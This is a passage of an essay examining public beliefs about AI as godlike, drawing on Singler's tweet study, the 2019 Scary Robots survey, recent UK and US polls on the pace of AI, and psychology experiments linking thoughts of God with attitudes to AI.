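The table has no row for jokes because Singler didn't count them. She thinks parody, metaphor and literal claims blur together in these tweets, and in the Farsight interview she says nobody can prove where a remark falls between the metaphorical and the metaphysical. The driver may have meant only that he was lucky. Complaints are easier to recognize, and they were rare. A separate search for "cursed by the algorithm" found only seven tweets.

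Singler argues that jokes matter anyway, because online talk can grow into a tradition that people later take seriously. She had studied this happening in Jediism, a religion based on the *Star Wars* films. About 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi in the 2001 census, many of them for fun, and a few groups now practice it in earnest. *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (Evolvi, 2023) uses the tweets to support the larger claim that technology has not driven religious thinking out of modern life. But 181 tweets in five years is only about three a month, and people can use religious phrases without believing in God, as atheists do when they say "thank God." Singler also says that the phrase is uncommon and that she is not trying to prove a trend.

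The god in the tweets is also fairly weak. The algorithm picks videos and passengers, and many users write of "algorithm gods" in the plural, since each platform has its own. Only a handful of users connect the algorithm with a machine that takes over. One of them lists the steps from the driver's remark to the *I, Robot* computer's line "You cannot be trusted with your own survival".

Singler describes one group of sincere believers, the Turing Church, whose co-founder Giulio Prisco expects people to find gods among the stars, build others as AI, and become gods themselves. His "Natural God" develops out of intelligent life until it has mastered space and time, much as AC does. Others with similar hopes for technology reject the comparison with gods. Yudkowsky once imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the world roughly as an operating system runs a computer. Mitchell Howe,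 who wrote a guide to the idea, argued that the Sysop would not be a god because it would not want worship, would take orders from mortals, and could take no credit for creating the universe. By these criteria, AC becomes a god only at the end of the story, when it creates a universe.

### What Britons expected in 2019

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the population of the United Kingdom. Eighty-five percent had heard of AI. Respondents read eight statements based on Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears, presented in random order and not labelled as hopes or fears. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely each was and whether it concerned or excited them. The table gives the percentages who chose 1 to 3 or 8 to 10 and leaves out those who chose 4 to 7.

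| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them | 55 | 35 | 12 | 51 | 8 |
| Make daily life easier | 53 | 48 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 30 | 16 | 45 | 7 |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30 | 42 | 7 | 34 | 17 |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20 | 18 | 25 | 51 | 8 |
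| Let people live forever | 19 | 19 | 28 | 21 | 25 |
| Become the perfect friend | 16 | 18 | 26 | 30 | 11 |
| Make people more machine than human | 13 | 12 | 30 | 38 | 8 |

The statement about powerful computers comes closest to the stories. Thirty percent of respondents thought it likely, nearly twice as many as thought it unlikely, and about one in five expected to feel its effects in their own lifetime. The paper says that "most respondents" thought this and three other statements likely, but none of the four reached 50 percent. A computer can be more powerful than us without being a god, as Colossus is before anyone worships it. Eternal life is closer to what gods offer, and more people thought that unlikely than likely.

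The survey could not detect Otto's mixture of dread and attraction. Concern was at one end of its scale and excitement at the other, so someone who felt both strongly would probably have chosen a 5 or a 6, the same score as someone who didn't care.

The survey also asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 61.8 percent said they did not. Some thought nobody would listen to them at their age, while others thought they lacked the expertise or that nobody could stop technology. One wrote, "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks." The people in Asimov's story give up control to a computer, but many respondents felt they had never had control, because companies, scientists and governments held it. This fits Chiang's view that fear of AI is partly fear of business.

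### Polls since ChatGPT

In an earlier British Science Association survey, 36 percent of the public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The question differs from the one in 2019, so the two figures don't show whether fear rose or fell.

*Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72 percent of 3,513 UK residents said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the newer survey took place in November 2024 and used a panel recruited at random, which is usually more reliable than a panel of volunteers. In a later King's College London poll, covered in ITPro's *British public deeply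 fearful of AI*, two-thirds of respondents wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and one in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest.

American polls in 2026 mostly measured opinion on how fast AI was advancing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, while 19 percent called the pace about right and 2 percent too slow. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In May, 71 percent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 51 percent were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25 percent optimistic. About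 three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans, independents and every age group still thought AI was moving too quickly.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said too slowly. The 64 percent is almost the same as Pew's figure from February, although the heads of AI companies had started calling for a slowdown in the meantime. The polls are not quite comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion.

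People can think AI is moving too fast without expecting a superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the poll. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. The figure measures what people want, not what they expect, just as people can want strict safety rules for airliners without expecting their own flight to crash. Many also doubt the politicians who would have to keep AI under control, since 39 percent told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

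### Gods and machines in the laboratory

Psychologists have looked for a link between gods and AI that people might not report in a poll. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, started from Geraci's idea that gods and AI are both frightening and attractive. They asked 76 psychology students at a French university, mostly women of about 19, how they felt about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions came from a scale of attitudes to God. Six were positive, such as whether the student could trust the being to protect them, and four were about anger and disappointment.

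A statistical method that groups similar answers put AI and robots together, then added gods to that group, and left humans and animals in a separate one. Students' negative feelings about gods accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in their negative feelings about machines, but for positive feelings the figure was only 7 percent. This supports the half of Geraci's idea about negative feelings much better than the half about positive ones.

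The paper is also inconsistent about students who were keener on new technology. Its results section says they felt more negatively about AI, robots and gods, but its closing discussion says this did not apply to gods.

In a second experiment, 49 people had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real French word. Half the real words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and half were neutral, such as "silhouette". Just before each string, a category name flashed on the screen for a quarter of a second. People recognized religious words 59 milliseconds faster than neutral ones after a reference to gods, and by the same margin after a reference to artificial beings. The gap was 8 milliseconds after a reference to humans and animals and 2 milliseconds after a neutral phrase.

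Spatola and Urbanska conclude that the mind stores ideas of AI and of gods close together. They call the link implicit, but they showed words for a quarter of a second, which is long enough to read them. Researchers who want to keep a word out of awareness usually show it for about a twentieth of a second. People can also associate two things without believing they are the same, as when the word "doctor" helps them recognize "nurse" faster. Anyone who has seen enough films and headlines about godlike AI would probably show the same effect without believing any of them.

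They also offer another explanation, that people may simply group together whatever is "not like me". The study could not test this because every being in it was natural, divine or artificial. If the students had also rated governments and large companies, which are powerful, distant and often disappointing, they might have rated them similarly to the gods as well.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. People prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations and relied less on human ones. The choices included films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The researchers thought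 this was because thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes. They found no support for another explanation they tested, that God and AI seem equally mysterious. So even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that people see AI as godlike.

Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI decisions. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the original study's five online experiments and found an effect that was not statistically different from zero. FORRT's replication database entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. Even at 0.03, thinking about God would account for less than a tenth of one percent of the differences in people's acceptance.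 Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed from the original ones.

In *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggest that their findings may have failed to replicate because of how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, but both explanations came after the replication failed and need a new experiment to test them. The original paper also used data on automated financial advice from 21 countries. Those countries differ in wealth, banking and much else besides religion, so the data can't replace the experiments.

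*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more, at least for a while. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or medicine. To avoid prompting the comparison with God, they asked only which fields people associated with such laws. They admit that this isn't quite the same thing.

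Psychologists disagree about how believers will respond to AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, suggests that humility, openness to wisdom and a readiness to see minds in things could make religious people more willing to take moral advice from AI. *God or the Machine?*, which surveyed 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, considers reasons for the opposite reaction, including the belief that God made people in his image and a dislike of "playing God".

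### Whether stories change minds

Spatola and Urbanska assumed that people got their ideas about AI mainly from films and television, because few had direct contact with it. The surveys give little direct support for this. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words for *Scary Robots*, only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. But people often forget where they got an idea, so fiction had probably influenced more than 14 of them.

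In the survey, 48 percent of men and 39 percent of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal suggest that the gap exists because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys. People with less education and income were also less likely to have heard of the idea. This surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

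Few experiments give people fiction about AI and then measure their opinions, and those that do concern robots rather than godlike machines. In a 2015 field experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had some people read a short story about a humanoid robot before they met it. Those readers found the robot less eerie than people who had read a factual leaflet or nothing. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have caused this opposition, or people who already disliked such weapons may have been drawn to the films.

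A story's popularity is not evidence that its readers expect its ending to come true, since plenty of people enjoy ghost stories without believing in ghosts. The readers who wrote to Asimov remembered how "The Last Question" ends, but nothing in their letters suggests that they expected a computer to make the next universe. Everyday use of AI also now competes with fiction in shaping people's ideas about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four American adults use chatbots every day, and one in ten use them for emotional support. In 2019, "the perfect friend" was among the least familiar of the eight statements.

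Researchers have better evidence that stories about AI influence language models than that they influence people, because researchers can control everything a model learns from. A test on people would still be cheap. Brown's "Answer" takes about a minute to read, so a polling company could randomly assign people to read it, "The Last Question" or a story without computers, then ask them a month later what they expect of AI. If 30 percent of people who read the story without computers expected computers to become more powerful than people, and one of the other stories raised this to 35 percent, the company would need about 1,400 readers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
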